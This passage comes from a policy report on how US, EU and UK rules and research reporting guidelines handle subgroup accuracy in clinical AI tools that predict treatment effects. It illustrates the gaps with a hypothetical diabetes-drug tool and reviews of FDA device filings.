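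Hospitals may need the maker's help to find out which inputs a tool uses. According to DLA Piper, a related federal rule requires developers of certified health-record software to disclose this. The health department proposed removing much of that requirement in December 2025, so hospitals would be wise to ask for the information in their contracts.

### European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, generally places software that provides information for treatment decisions in class IIa or higher, so an independent organisation called a notified body must assess it before sale. The regulation has no general exemption for software whose reasoning a doctor can review. The maker must provide clinical evidence that the device is safe and performs as intended in its target population, but the regulation doesn't explicitly require results for each demographic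 group or set a maximum acceptable error.

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, is more specific. It classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device that a notified body must assess. Makers of high-risk systems must use data that are relevant and "sufficiently representative", and check the data for biases that could affect health or lead to discrimination. Where appropriate, the instructions must state how well the system performs for specific groups. The act doesn't define how many patients are sufficient, and its accuracy requirements don't distinguish between predicting an outcome and predicting a treatment effect.

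Makers must also design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override it and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's advice. Human oversight may help with visible mistakes, but the evidence in the previous section suggests that it is weak protection against an error that affects a whole group.

None of these high-risk duties applies to medical devices yet. The act originally set them to start on August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028 at the latest. A month later it proposed moving medical devices to a part of the act where most of the high-risk duties wouldn't apply to them directly. Makers should check the current text of the act before relying on these dates.

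### United Kingdom

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the UK. Great Britain still uses regulations from 2002, based on older EU law, while Northern Ireland follows the current EU device rules. Under the 2002 regulations, much decision support software falls into class I, the lowest-risk class. The maker registers the software with the MHRA and declares that it meets the rules, usually without an outside assessment. The MHRA plans to move many of these tools into higher classes. Since June 2025, makers have had stronger duties to monitor their devices after sale.

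The 2002 regulations don't mention representative training data or results by group. In 2021, the MHRA, the FDA and Canada's regulator published principles that recommend representative data, but these are advisory and contain no numbers. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* describes an October 2026 conference where US and UK regulators discussed rules better suited to generative AI, which is a different kind of product from treatment-effect models.

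### Reporting guidelines

Researchers have written guidelines that deal more directly with prediction. These aren't law, though journals can require authors to follow them.

**The PATH Statement** (Kent and colleagues, 2020) is about predicting treatment effects from randomised trials. It recommends sorting patients by their predicted risk without treatment, often into quarters, and reporting the drug's absolute effect in each quarter. It advises more caution with models that let many characteristics change the effect, because these easily fit noise rather than real differences. This advice is good protection against the kind of failure seen in the stroke models. But women over 75 could be spread across all four quarters, so the results could look right in each quarter even if the predictions for these women were wrong.

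**TRIPOD+AI** (Collins and colleagues, 2024) is a 27-item checklist for papers on models that predict a diagnosis or an outcome. Authors should report performance with confidence intervals, including for key groups, and justify their sample size. They could comply by justifying the total sample size, even if one group had only 30 patients.

**STANDING Together** (Alderman and colleagues, 2024) gives 29 recommendations on health datasets, 18 for people who document them and 11 for people who use them. Dataset users should identify in advance which groups are at risk of harm and evaluate the AI in each. The recommendations cover health AI in general and include no specific test for predicted treatment effects.

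**The GUIDE statement** (Ladin and colleagues, 2024) covers race in clinical prediction models. A 14-person panel agreed on 31 items, including advice on how to check whether a model is valid in each racial group and when race might be a reasonable input. The panel explicitly separated prediction from causal inference, so its advice doesn't automatically apply to treatment-effect models.

The table gives the position in December 2026.

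| Rule or guideline | Status | Results by group? | Minimum sample or tolerable error? | Predicted effects or outcomes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA draft on AI devices | Advice, not final | Recommended | No | Mostly diagnosis and outcomes |
| FDA decision support guidance | Final advice | Recommends telling doctors about untested or weak groups | No | Covers treatment advice, but has no test of predicted effects |
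| US diversity action plans | Law, but the duty hasn't started | No, enrolment goals only | No | Neither |
| 45 CFR 92.210 | Binding on hospitals and insurers | No | No | Covers treatment tools, but has no accuracy test |
| EU device regulation | Binding | Not explicitly | No | Doesn't distinguish them |
| EU AI Act | Law, but not yet applied to devices | Yes, where appropriate | No | Doesn't distinguish them |
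| UK device regulations | Binding | Not explicitly | No | Doesn't distinguish them |
| PATH Statement | Advice | By predicted risk, not demographic group | No | Predicted effects |
| TRIPOD+AI | Advice | Yes | No, but authors must justify sample size | Outcomes |
| STANDING Together | Advice | Yes | No | Doesn't distinguish them |
| GUIDE statement | Advice | Yes, by race | No | Outcomes |

Of the 11 documents, only the PATH Statement was written for predicted treatment effects, and it doesn't call for results by demographic group. None of the 11 sets a minimum number of patients per group or a maximum acceptable error.

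### One tool under all these rules

A hypothetical company sells a tool for choosing between drug A and drug B in type 2 diabetes. The tool uses the age, sex, weight, blood sugar and kidney function in a patient's record to rank the two drugs by predicted benefit. Its training data included few women over 75 with poor kidney function. Women in this group do 1 point better on drug B, but the tool predicts they will do 4 points better on drug A, a group error of 5 points.

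| Market | What the company has to file |
|---|---|
| US, if the tool meets all four exemption conditions | Nothing with FDA |
| US, if the tool is a device that needs FDA's authorisation | A marketing submission with evidence of safety and effectiveness. Results by group are advisable under the draft |
| EU | Technical documents and a clinical evaluation for a notified body. The AI Act may later add evidence on representative data and performance by group |
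| Great Britain, if class I | A registration with the MHRA, supported by the company's own declaration and technical file |

A US hospital that buys the tool must also recognise that it uses age and sex, and make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

Suppose the company does more than the law requires and reports how accurately the tool predicts blood sugar in these women. As with the depression model, errors on the two drugs could largely cancel out. If half the women take each drug, and the tool predicts a fall that is 3 points too large on drug A and 2 points too small on drug B, the reported average error would be only half a point.

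Reporting the two drugs separately would reveal the problem if there were enough patients. But the company might publish one set of results for everyone over 75 and another for everyone with poor kidney function. Both sets could look acceptable if the error were confined to women over 75 with poor kidney function. A regulator could ask for the missing comparison, but no rule specifically requires it.

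### How often makers report results by group

Public documents for authorised AI devices often lack basic information about patients. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024) examined the FDA's summaries for 692 devices authorised up to 2023. Only 3.6% reported the race or ethnicity of the people in the validation studies, and 81.6% did not report their age.

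In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker and colleagues (2025) looked at 903 devices and found a clinical performance study for 505 of them. Of those 505, 28.7% had sex-specific data and 23.2% addressed age groups.

These figures cover only the public record, and FDA may have seen more. Most of the devices read medical images, and FDA authorised nearly all of them before it published its 2025 draft. So the reviews can't show how makers of treatment-effect estimators behave, or whether the draft has improved reporting. They suggest that hospitals can't count on finding results for a particular patient group in public documents.

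Researchers don't follow the PATH Statement consistently either. A scoping review by Selby, Maas and colleagues, *Impact of the PATH Statement on Analysis and Reporting of Heterogeneity of Treatment Effect in Clinical Trials*, covered 65 trial reports. The reviewers judged the differences in effect credible for 87% of the models that grouped patients by risk, but for only 32% of those that modelled effects directly, as most treatment-effect estimators do.

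### Too heavy or too weak?

Industry has objected to several of the US documents. McCarty (2025), in *Device makers wary of FDA guidance for AI-enabled software functions*, reports that two large trade associations found the AI draft at least partly redundant with existing guidance. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics of the 2022 decision support guidance argued that FDA had added conditions Congress never wrote into the law. FDA's commissioner presented the 2026 revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation". Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the agency made these changes without seeking public comment, which is unusual for revisions this large.

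Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to create a separate framework for AI models that academic medical centres build and use themselves. He thinks these models should be neither regulated as commercial devices nor left unregulated, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. Oversight matters for underrepresented groups because a hospital that builds its own treatment-effect model may have only a few dozen patients from such a group to test it on.

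The industry's concern about cost is strongest against a rule that every group must be large enough for a conclusive test. As the blood-thinner example showed, such a test can require thousands of patients from a single group. Few companies could run one for a single group, let alone for 20, so the rule could keep useful tools from everyone.

A reporting duty would cost much less. Regulators could require makers that have trial data to publish the group error for predicted effects, with its confidence interval and minimum detectable error, and to label a group "unresolved" if it is too small to judge. The maker of the imagined diabetes tool would then have to report that it had too few women over 75 with poor kidney function to judge its predictions for them. A hospital could switch off the predictions for these women or look for more evidence before using them, although the reporting wouldn't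 make the predictions better.
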